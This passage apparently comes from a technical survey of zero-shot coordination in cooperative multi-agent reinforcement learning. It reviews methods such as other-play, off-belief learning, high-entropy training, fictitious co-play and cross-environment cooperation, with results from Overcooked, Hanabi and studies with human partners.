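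To test this, they trained imitation models on recorded games between people and used one model as a stand-in for a human partner. Self-play agents and agents trained together in a population scored far lower with the stand-in than with themselves. An agent trained with a separate imitation model did much better with the stand-in. The pattern was the same but weaker in games with real people.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that used no reinforcement learning. It computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, made its first move in that plan, and planned again after seeing what the partner did. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, its score also dropped sharply with the human stand-in. An agent can therefore fail with people simply because it expects them to play perfectly, whether or not it was trained by reinforcement learning.

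A human partner may not follow an agent's conventions, and may also create situations the agent has never seen. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published and saw signs of the second problem, even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When the human put plates on several counters, the agents stood still in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had all the skills they needed to carry on cooking.

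Gessler and colleagues then ran the test suggested by the Button Game. They trained ten PPO agents in ordinary self-play and ten more with a procedure called state augmentation:

1. Pair the ten agents in every combination and record their games.
2. Save every tenth state in a shared pool.
3. Train each agent in self-play again, starting each episode from a random state in the pool.
4. Repeat the cycle ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

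An agent trained in this way learns to continue from the situations that other agents create, but never trains with those agents.

| Kitchen | Ordinary SP | Ordinary XP | Gap | Augmented SP | Augmented XP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
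| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

*Average scores over 500 episodes per pairing. Gaps come from unrounded scores.*

Two of the kitchens had no gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination the gap almost disappeared, and in Counter Circuit it fell by more than half. No pair of augmented agents failed completely in any kitchen, whereas many ordinary pairs did in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination.

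The conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination but weaker for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. Augmentation also raised the self-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so some of the improvement there came from better cooking. All ten agents practised from the same pool of states, which could also have helped them settle on similar habits. Still, training that involved no unfamiliar partners more than doubled the cross-play score in two kitchens. A new method that does well in these kitchens may therefore have succeeded by giving agents broader experience, without solving the problem of conventions.

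### Kitchens that require communication

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that broad experience would not be enough. A cook who can see the recipe often has to communicate it to one who cannot. The cooks can do this by moving in a certain way or by putting an ingredient on a counter, but these signals have no fixed meaning. The benchmark's three types of kitchen offer different ways around this problem.

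Grounded Coordination adapts Cat & Dog to a kitchen. Only one cook can see the recipe indicator. That cook can invent a signal or give up some reward to press a button that displays the recipe to the other cook. Pressing the button corresponds to removing the wall in Cat & Dog.

In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but both cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to agree on a code as they play. For example, if an onion on the middle counter preceded a successful delivery, they can use the same signal for the same recipe next time. A policy that always uses one code cannot succeed with every partner, so the agents must adapt during the episode.

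Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback. The cook who knows the recipe has to show it by starting to cook, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients in the pot.

State augmentation helped much less in most of these kitchens. In the ring-shaped Grounded Coordination kitchen, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores was 183 points with state augmentation and 175 with ordinary self-play. In recordings, self-play agents signalled with ingredients on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stopped moving or kept delivering the wrong soup.

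### Other-play

The best-known remedies for conflicting conventions change training so that arbitrary conventions no longer increase reward. Hu and colleagues proposed the first, other-play, in the 2020 paper that defined zero-shot coordination. They explained it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. In self-play, agents learn to agree on one of the 1-point levers. Strangers who each choose among those nine at random match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

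The nine levers are symmetric, meaning that someone could swap their labels without changing the game. Other-play uses a list of such symmetries, $\Phi$, which the designer must supply. It trains the policy to maximise

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right)\right],$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In practice, the software draws a new relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode and translates that agent's observations and actions. The rest of the training stays the same.

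In Cat & Dog, other-play would swap "cat" and "dog" for one player half the time, reversing the meaning of its code. Bob would then misread the light half the time, and signalling would average zero. Removing the wall would still earn 5, so training would favour it. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so other-play may relabel one agent's red as the other's blue. A private rule such as "a blue hint means discard your oldest card" then stops working. Rank hints still work because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game.

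Hu and colleagues applied other-play to the strongest self-play method for Hanabi at the time. The original agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Without other-play, also training the agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable raised it to 17.65. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

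They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The average score was 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the cards played even in lost games. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed. Its training method therefore reliably produced conventions that people did not share.

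Other-play cannot remove a convention that does not depend on a listed symmetry. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Demo Cook kitchen, where relabelling the ingredients did not stop agents from developing conventions tied to fixed positions on the map. When the researchers centred each observation on the agent, other-play's cross-play score reached about 117, compared with the 47 that Gessler and colleagues had reported.

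Even a complete list of symmetries may leave more than one solution. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds. Two players try to choose the same lever, see each other's choice and then play again. If they matched in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Each plan is optimal under other-play because it works whatever the levers are called, but an agent that repeats will fail with one that switches.

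### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues address the way agents interpret each other's past moves. An agent needs some assumption about why its partner acted as it did, and self-play lets that assumption drift towards a private code. Off-belief learning fixes it in advance. The agent interprets all past moves as if a reference policy $\pi_0$ had made them, while assuming that everyone will play the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of an action is

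$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[\text{return from taking } a \text{ in } \tau \text{ and playing } \pi_1 \text{ afterwards}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the full history of the game, $\tau^i$ is the part that agent $i$ has seen, and $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each possible full history if $\pi_0$ made the past moves. The new policy gives higher probability to actions with higher values.

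Suppose $\pi_0$ chooses at random in Cat & Dog, and Bob sees the light on. A random Alice is as likely to turn it on for a cat as for a dog, so guessing earns Bob 0 on average. He does better to end the game for 0.5. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal and earn 10. For Alice, using the light is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game 1, and removing the wall 10 − 5 = 5. Removing the wall is best, and all ten runs of off-belief learning found this solution.

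It matters that only past moves are treated as random. Hu and colleagues also tested a method that starts from a random partner and trains each new policy as the best reply to the previous one. Its first policy ended the game for 1 point, because removing the wall is useless when the partner guesses at random.

In Hanabi, a neural network first learns to estimate a player's hidden hand from games in which everyone moves at random. Then, whenever the agent chooses a move during training, the software samples a possible hand from this network and simulates the move and the partner's reply with that hand, and the agent learns from the result. The agent can still use the literal content of a hint, because a card that a random player points out as green really is green.

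The resulting agents averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, which shows roughly what a team can score in Hanabi without any conventions. They knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. The researchers then repeated the training with this policy as the new $\pi_0$, so that agents could assume their partners had given useful hints. After four levels, the agents scored 23.76 in cross-play. Their score with a bot that imitated human players rose from 13.56 to 16.76, compared with 8.55 for other-play agents.

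Hu and colleagues proved that each $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$ if players move in turn and the designers fix one setting for randomness. Designers who agree on $\pi_0$ and this setting should therefore end up with compatible agents. For games with simultaneous moves, they must also agree on an order in which to treat the moves. Each level requires more training, and the method needs a simulator that can continue the game from an imagined state.

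### High-entropy training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a much simpler remedy. PPO already includes a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the policy,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau) \log \pi(a \mid \tau),$$

which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Designers multiply the bonus by a coefficient $\beta$, which they usually keep small. Forkel and colleagues made it much larger during training. Afterwards they removed the randomness by always choosing the most probable action.

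They illustrate the effect with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time:

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent chooses 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent chooses 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, the two players learn to both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, for a score of 2. Agents from separate runs score either 2 or −2 when paired, averaging 0. If the partner chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 are each worth a third of a point on average, while action 3 is worth 1. A large entropy bonus keeps both agents close to random play, so each learns to favour action 3.

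When training settles, the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, where $Q(a)$ is its expected return with the current partner. With $\beta = 1.2$, the agents choose action 3 about 44 per cent of the time and each of the others about 28 per cent, which earns roughly 0.69 points on average. If they then always take their most probable action, they choose action 3 and are certain to score 1. In this game, the agents stopped forming incompatible conventions somewhere between $\beta = 1.0$ and $\beta = 1.2$.

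Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, an idealised version of the training reaches the same policy from any starting point. That policy treats interchangeable actions alike, without the designer having to list the symmetries.

The policy that all runs agree on may still be a bad one. Forkel and colleagues give a small game where it is worse than another policy that also respects the symmetries, and they found the same problem in a cooperative card game called Yokai. Benintendi and colleagues built a game in which respecting the symmetries cannot help. Two players see the same five interchangeable cards, but the order and colours differ between players. They can point at cards for seven steps, and then each must privately choose the same card. No card is a safe choice, so the players have to agree on one during the episode. Other-play and high-entropy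 training both stayed at chance level in cross-play. Benintendi and colleagues' own method, which showed each agent where its partner's network was attending, succeeded 82 per cent of the time. The other methods did not have this information, so the result mainly confirms that strangers need some signal to agree on a target.

### Hanabi scores with familiar and human-like partners

Chirra and colleagues compared several of these methods in two-player Hanabi in November 2026, scoring lost games as zero. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent learns from its own observations and treats its partner as part of the environment. The last two columns show agents' scores when paired with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows conventions used by human players.

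| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning with IPPO, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

Forkel and colleagues trained agents with a high entropy coefficient and otherwise fairly standard settings. This removed almost the whole gap between self-play and cross-play performance while barely reducing self-play performance. The result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce agents that work only with their training partners.

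With the human-trained bots, however, the high-entropy agents scored 11.64, no better than plain IPPO. Separate runs had converged on the same way of playing, but it wasn't how people play. The two versions of off-belief learning both score about 24 in cross-play, yet with the human-trained bots one scores 19.70 and the other 14.92. Cross-play between runs of one method is therefore a poor guide to how well its agents will play with people.

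No method in the table scored above 6 with Will-Hanabi, although two copies of that bot average 21.05. The bot's conventions were agreed on by a community of players, and an agent that learns only from the rules cannot know them. Chirra and colleagues argue that researchers studying zero-shot coordination have overlooked such cases, in which people share conventions before they play together. Programs written by language models did better with this bot, even without a description of its conventions.

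### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many partners so that it learns to adjust. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their version fictitious co-play. They train 32 agents separately in self-play and save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. They then freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent to get the best average score with them. Agents from different runs follow different conventions, and the early copies play like beginners. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

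Including the early copies helped considerably. When paired with a model trained on human games, the full method delivered an average of 10.6 soups per episode across five kitchens, compared with 4.7 without the early copies. With partners that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The early copies make mistakes and leave objects in odd places, so practising with them also exposes the agent to unfamiliar situations. Fictitious co-play even beat an agent that had trained with a model of human play. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than the alternatives, and participants preferred it as a partner.

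The method prepares an agent only for the kinds of behaviour in its pool of training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although onion soup is quicker. Every partner in the pool makes onion soup because that earns the most reward, so the agent spoils the tomato soup when it works with this person. Adding more self-play partners would not help, because they would all pursue the same reward.

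A larger pool can also make it harder to learn to adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass and score 0. He then sees the answer. If every number has its own letter, there are 24 possible codes. Bob could pass the first time he sees a letter, remember the answer and guess correctly from then on.

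As the pool of Alices grew, a single Bob trained with all of them tended towards one fixed strategy that did reasonably well on average. Ni and colleagues instead grouped partners that played well together and trained a specialist for each group. A separate network estimated a new partner's intentions, and the software chose the specialist for the closest group. This method did better than a single agent in the signalling game and Overcooked, and its advantage grew with the size of the pool.

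### Recurrent agents that learn to model their partners

An agent doesn't necessarily need a separate component to model its partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) used PPO to train ordinary recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, in Overcooked. The only training signal was the reward for cooking. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. To assign the jobs well, it had to find out what each partner was good at.

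The agent's test partners had new combinations of speeds, including some faster and slower than any in training. With these partners, the agent did better than both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at.

To see what the network had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode the classifier did no better than one trained on random data, but its accuracy rose as the agent and its partner worked together. When the researchers repeated the training without letting the agent assign jobs, its memory contained much less information about the partner, even less than the memory of the agent trained with only one partner. Training with varied partners therefore taught the network little about them unless it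 could use the information to earn more reward.

The agent could also adjust during an episode. In one test, the researchers swapped its partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths. The rate of soup deliveries dropped, then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs. The agent had trained with similar changes of partner.

In another experiment, agents could observe only their own position, direction and held object, and the contents of their grid cell. They could not see their partners or assign jobs, and the partners ranged from reliable to very erratic. These "blind" agents still delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

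These results contradict any general claim that RL agents cannot adapt to strangers. But the partners differed in speed and reliability, and a partner's speed means the same thing in every training run. An agent can learn to recognise a slow cook without learning to decode an unfamiliar signal. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not test whether their agents could decode such signals, and they tested only in Overcooked.

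## New layouts: training on one environment and on many

An agent trained in one kitchen often can't cook in another, even when its partner is a copy of itself. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) trained a network in one of the five standard kitchens, and its score dropped steeply when they tested it in all five. The same kind of network averaged about 217 points per episode when it trained in all five at once, so the network was large enough to learn every kitchen, and the first agent failed because it had practised in only one.

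### What an agent learns from one kitchen

Suppose the pot always stands in the third cell of the top wall. A cook can follow the rule "carry the onion to the pot" or the rule "carry the onion to the third cell". Both rules produce the same moves and so the same reward, which means the reward doesn't favour the more general rule. Jha and colleagues think that agents trained in one kitchen learn low-level sequences such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact" rather than the task's structure, which is to cook onions and deliver them.

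One of the grids the network receives marks the pots, but in a single kitchen this grid is the same at every step. It therefore acts like a constant inside the network, and the agent can earn full reward without learning how its moves should depend on where the pots are. If the pots are then in different places, the network receives a grid it has never processed, and the agent has learned little about how to respond to it.

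When the pot's position varies between episodes, the two rules no longer lead to the same reward. Going to the third cell works only in the few kitchens with a pot there, while going to the pot works in all of them, so training strengthens the general rule.

Jha and colleagues looked for this difference by recording where agents went in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent had learned to circle the central counter clockwise, and another anticlockwise. Each kept to a fixed route with at most one pot on it, and the two struggled when they played together. Agents trained in many kitchens covered the floor more evenly. They spent most of their time next to the pots, onions, plates and serving area, and they could work with both self-play agents.

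### Why a few environments may not be enough

Training on a few more kitchens may not solve the problem. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain this with the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. With reinforcement learning, it learns to use the map, because it can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows.

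Ghosh and colleagues treat the agent's ignorance as part of the problem it has to solve. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be all the evidence available from the training environments, and let $P(e \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the probability, given this evidence, that the new environment is $e$. If $J_e(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, the agent's expected return in the new environment is

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim P(e \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_e(\pi)\right].$$

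The agent is in effect playing a game in which its environment is drawn at random from those that fit the evidence, and it isn't told which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is the single-agent version of a Dec-POMDP, and "epistemic" means the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. An agent can see the entire state, as cooks do in the original Overcooked, and still not know how the environment will respond to its actions.

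The best policy in such a game usually needs a memory, because everything that happens during the episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a guessing task. An agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture, and it loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. Suppose an agent has 20 guesses, and its training makes "shirt" 90 per cent likely and "coat" 10 per cent likely for a new picture (the numbers are invented). Three policies give very different results:

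- An agent that always gives its most likely answer says "shirt" every time. It loses 20 points whenever the answer is "coat", or 2 points on average.
- An agent that remembers its wrong guesses says "shirt" and then "coat". It loses 0.1 points on average.
- An agent without memory does best to guess at random. If it gives the right answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, it makes about $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses, so it should minimise $\sum_y P(y)/\pi(y)$. The solution makes $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\sqrt{P(y)}$. Here it says "shirt" 75 per cent of the time and loses about 0.6 points on average.

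All three policies could get a perfect score in training, where the agent knows every picture. Standard reinforcement learning finds the first one, because an agent that is always right never needs a second guess. In the experiment, the trained agent kept repeating its wrong answers.

Ghosh and colleagues found similar failures in Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. An agent trained with PPO on only 50 levels of a maze game did worse in new mazes than it had before training, when it moved at random. Their method, which trains four policies on different samples of the levels and penalises them for disagreeing, avoided this decline. They also proved that extra randomness doesn't solve the problem in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. High-entropy training, which led separately trained Hanabi agents to play the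 same way, therefore won't necessarily help agents in new environments.

These experiments involve single agents, but the reasoning also applies to a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the cook tries to use a pot and nothing happens, it should try something else. Training in one kitchen doesn't teach this, because the first attempt always works there. The uncertainty shrinks with enough training environments, just as the robot could learn to read any map if it trained in enough zoos.

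### Cross-environment cooperation

Jha and colleagues tested whether a very large number of environments is enough, and whether it also helps with new partners. Population-based training usually varies the partner and keeps one kitchen. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), does the reverse. The agent plays only with copies of itself, but in a different kitchen each time:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J(\pi, \pi; m, g_0)\right].$$

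They began with the small grid game described earlier, which they call Dual Destination. Both agents gain 3 points for every step they spend on different green squares, and every step costs 1 point. An ideal player takes three steps to reach the right square, then gains a net 2 points for each of the other 97 steps. Its total is 191 points out of a possible 200, or 0.955.

The CEC agents trained with random starting positions and random green squares, but never with the one fixed arrangement the other agents trained in. They scored 0.931 in that arrangement with partners from other training runs, and 0.966 in 100 other new arrangements. Ordinary self-play agents failed with new partners even in the arrangement they had trained in. Agents trained by fictitious co-play, which uses a varied population of partners, coped with new partners in that arrangement but failed when the squares moved.

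Jha and colleagues also tested a harder version, adding two pink squares so that agents could earn the reward on either colour. CEC still did best, but its score with new partners fell to 0.404 in the fixed arrangement and 0.446 in new ones. Fictitious co-play scored 0.251 and 0.005. CEC's score probably fell partly because partners now have to settle on a colour, and agents can't learn which colour to prefer from seeing the squares moved around.

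CEC also needed memory, as expected from the argument about uncertainty. In Dual Destination, agents with a recurrent network reached the maximum reward within 300 million steps, while agents without one couldn't reach a positive reward.

### A generator of kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that makes a new kitchen for training as follows:

1. Choose the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and remove everything else.
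2. Place an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point where the cooks can reach them.
3. Place a second set of these objects on the remaining walls.
4. Put the two cooks at random positions, on opposite sides if a wall divides the kitchen.
5. Rotate half of the kitchens by 90 degrees, then surround each with extra wall so that every kitchen fills a nine-by-nine grid.
6. Discard the kitchen if its objects match the arrangement in one of the test kitchens.

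The program can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens and is fast enough to train an agent for 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor. Jha and colleagues compared CEC with self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, which trains in one kitchen. They trained every method for 3 billion steps with each of six random seeds. In E3T, an agent plays with a copy of itself that sometimes moves at random, while an extra network learns to predict the partner's next action.

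Across the five standard kitchens, CEC agents scored higher with unfamiliar partners than all three kinds of single-kitchen agent, although only the single-kitchen agents had trained in those kitchens. CEC agents also scored highest in another 100 kitchens from the generator, which no agent had seen and where fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. Jha and colleagues conclude that varying the environment can improve cooperation with new partners more than varying the partners does.

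The result is less surprising given the state-augmentation experiments, which suggested that agents fail in the standard kitchens mostly because new partners lead them into unfamiliar situations. An agent that trains in many kitchens meets far more situations. Its partner, a copy of itself, also behaves in more varied ways because each kitchen requires different routes and jobs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes CEC as a way to create varied partners by changing the layout.

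Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. E3T agents, which had trained in these kitchens, scored highest with people. CEC agents came second without having trained there, ahead of self-play and fictitious co-play. People nevertheless rated the CEC agents as the most adaptable, consistent and enjoyable partners, and the least frustrating. The statistical evidence is strongest for a version of CEC that had extra training in the test kitchen. People rated it significantly higher than E3T.

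CEC agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to get out of the way, which is useful in almost any kitchen. This habit could also explain the agents' lower scores, because an agent that gives way to an inefficient person delivers fewer soups.

An agent can easily lose some of its general skill once that skill no longer affects its reward. Jha and colleagues made five copies of a trained CEC agent and trained each in one of the standard kitchens for another 100 million steps, a thirtieth of the length of the original training. With unfamiliar partners, the copies did much better than the original agent in their own kitchens. In the 100 new kitchens they did worse, averaging about 42 points.

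### Kitchens from a different generator

The CEC agents in these experiments trained on kitchens similar to the test kitchens. The training kitchens had the same walls as the five standard test kitchens, and the other 100 test kitchens came from the generator that produced the training kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that this amounts to training on variations of the test.

In the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, a benchmark by Ruhdorfer and colleagues, a program generates kitchens by placing up to 15 walls and one or two of each object on an empty grid, rather than starting from the standard kitchens. They compared four ways of choosing training kitchens. Domain randomisation draws them at random. Prioritised level replay (PLR) returns to random kitchens that seem useful for learning, and ACCEL makes small edits to earlier kitchens. PAIRED trains a second network to design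 kitchens that suit the agent's current ability.

They tested the agents in the five standard kitchens and in 32 others, most of which they made by mirroring, rotating or squeezing a simple square kitchen. In both tests, each agent played with a copy of itself. The table gives the average points per episode.

| Training kitchens | Five standard kitchens | 32 other kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
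| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Variations of the standard kitchens (CEC) | not tested | 0.5 |
| The five standard kitchens themselves | 216.8 | not tested |

A soup is worth 20 points, so even the PAIRED agents delivered less than one soup per episode on average in the standard kitchens. They delivered at least two in only 14.6 per cent of episodes. They did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects. Their scores also varied widely between kitchens that differed only by a rotation or reflection, so they had not learned a strategy that carries over between them.

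The CEC agents, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained for this comparison, delivered about one soup in every 43 episodes in the 32 kitchens. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and don't examine what the agents did wrong. Still, the low score suggests CEC agents depend on something the standard kitchens and their variations share, rather than on a general understanding of kitchens.

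It is less clear why the other agents did so badly. Nobody could make soup in about a quarter of the random training kitchens, and many others required long detours. The agents also trained for about 400 million steps, far fewer than the 3 billion in Jha and colleagues' experiments. Longer training might have helped, although the PAIRED agents had already stopped improving in their training kitchens and still did poorly in new ones.

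Together, the two studies suggest that the number of training kitchens matters less than their content. Agents learned to cook in new kitchens when the training kitchens were all solvable and resembled the test kitchens. A generator can produce an almost unlimited number of kitchens without including the narrow corridors and handovers that an agent will face later.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

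Jha and colleagues tried varying both environments and partners in training, since the two may pose different problems. They combined CEC with E3T, so that the agent's partner made random moves in kitchens that kept changing. The combination averaged 28 points with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC alone. After two billion training steps, its reward was about half that of CEC. Jha and colleagues suspect that the random moves made learning too noisy, and that a larger network and longer training might help.

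Zhang and colleagues later reported a combination that worked, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which has two stages. First, they train several agents separately by CEC and save copies from early, middle and late in training. Then they freeze these copies and train a new agent to cooperate with them, again in a different kitchen each time. For Overcooked, they saved three copies of each of six agents, and each stage lasted 3 billion steps per agent.

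The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next. A recurrent network condenses everything the agent has seen into a list of numbers $z_t$. From $z_t$ and the agent's own action $a_t$, a second network predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$. Training adds a penalty for poor predictions, so the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\, \rho \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \rho; m, g_0)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right],$$

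where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The next state depends on what the partner does as well as on the kitchen. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, for example, the agent can predict the pot's contents only by predicting whether the partner will put the onion in. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to keep track of its partner's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, scores with unfamiliar partners dropped clearly.

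The trained agents could predict their partners' movements better than chance, including when the partner was a person. Their predictions were more accurate in games where the person and the agent scored well together, possibly because skilled players move more predictably.

### A test with new partners and new environments

Zhang and colleagues used their foraging game, in which two agents have to meet at the same goal, to compare the effects of varying partners and varying goal locations in training. They tested agents on combinations of familiar and new partners and goal locations. All the methods did well when both were familiar. Training with varied partners alone did not prepare agents for moved goals, and CEC, which varies the goals, did not fully prepare them for new partners. When the partner and the goal locations were both new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP, the only method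 that handled both changes.

The result qualifies the claim that varied environments are enough. Each CEC agent had trained with copies of itself, and moving the goals did not stop it from forming habits that other agents didn't share. Zhang and colleagues found similar differences between CEC agents in Overcooked. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some agents holding an onion tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. An agent trained with a group of such partners has to cope with both habits.

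The results in Dual Destination and the foraging game are compatible. CEC agents came close to a perfect score with new partners in Dual Destination, so training on varied environments can sometimes be enough. But the version with two colours shows that agents trained this way can also fall well short of a perfect score when partners have more ways to coordinate. How much varied environments help with new partners therefore depends on how much the partners have to settle between themselves.

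CECP also beat CEC in Overcooked, both in the five standard kitchens and in 100 new ones from the generator. As before, agents trained in one kitchen failed in the new ones. Zhang and colleagues asked 73 people to play in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent. CECP scored highest with these players, who rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents.

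These six methods did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC when paired with people in the same two kitchens, so it is unclear whether CECP, which didn't train in those kitchens, would beat the strongest known specialist. The new kitchens came from Jha and colleagues' generator, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues' objection also applies to CECP.

CECP's advantage probably doesn't come from unusually varied partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners disagreed about what to do in the same situation, with zero meaning complete agreement. Averaged over the standard kitchens, the figure was 0.30 for CECP's partners and 0.31 for those in fictitious co-play. However, CECP agents met their partners in many more kitchens.

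### Choosing partners and kitchens during training

CECP is expensive because it needs a population of trained partners before the main training can begin. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, avoid this by creating partners during training. Each partner is a mixture of the agent's current policy $\pi$ and a random policy $\pi_r$:

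$$\pi_p = \varepsilon\, \pi_r + (1 - \varepsilon)\, \pi.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ the partner is a copy of the agent, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ it moves entirely at random. E3T uses a fixed $\varepsilon$, often 0.5. Unsupervised Partner Design draws a new value between 0 and 1 for each partner, and makes some of the random policies favour certain actions, such as moving left. The agent plays ten trial games with each candidate partner, and the method keeps the partners with which the agent's scores vary most. If the agent always fails or always succeeds with a partner, its scores vary little and it probably has little to learn from that partner.

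Ruhdorfer and colleagues first tested the method within single kitchens. It averaged 94.4 points across the five standard ones with a varied set of new partners, compared with 76.8 for E3T and 45.2 for fictitious co-play. It also scored highest with people and got better overall ratings, although only 12 people took part.

The method can also choose partners and kitchens together. Raw variance is then misleading because some kitchens allow much higher scores than others, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues divide it by the square of the average score. Suppose the agent's scores alternate between 0 and 40 in one kitchen and between 180 and 220 in another. The variance is 400 in both, but the ratio is 1 in the first kitchen and 0.01 in the second, so the method selects the first, where the agent still often fails.

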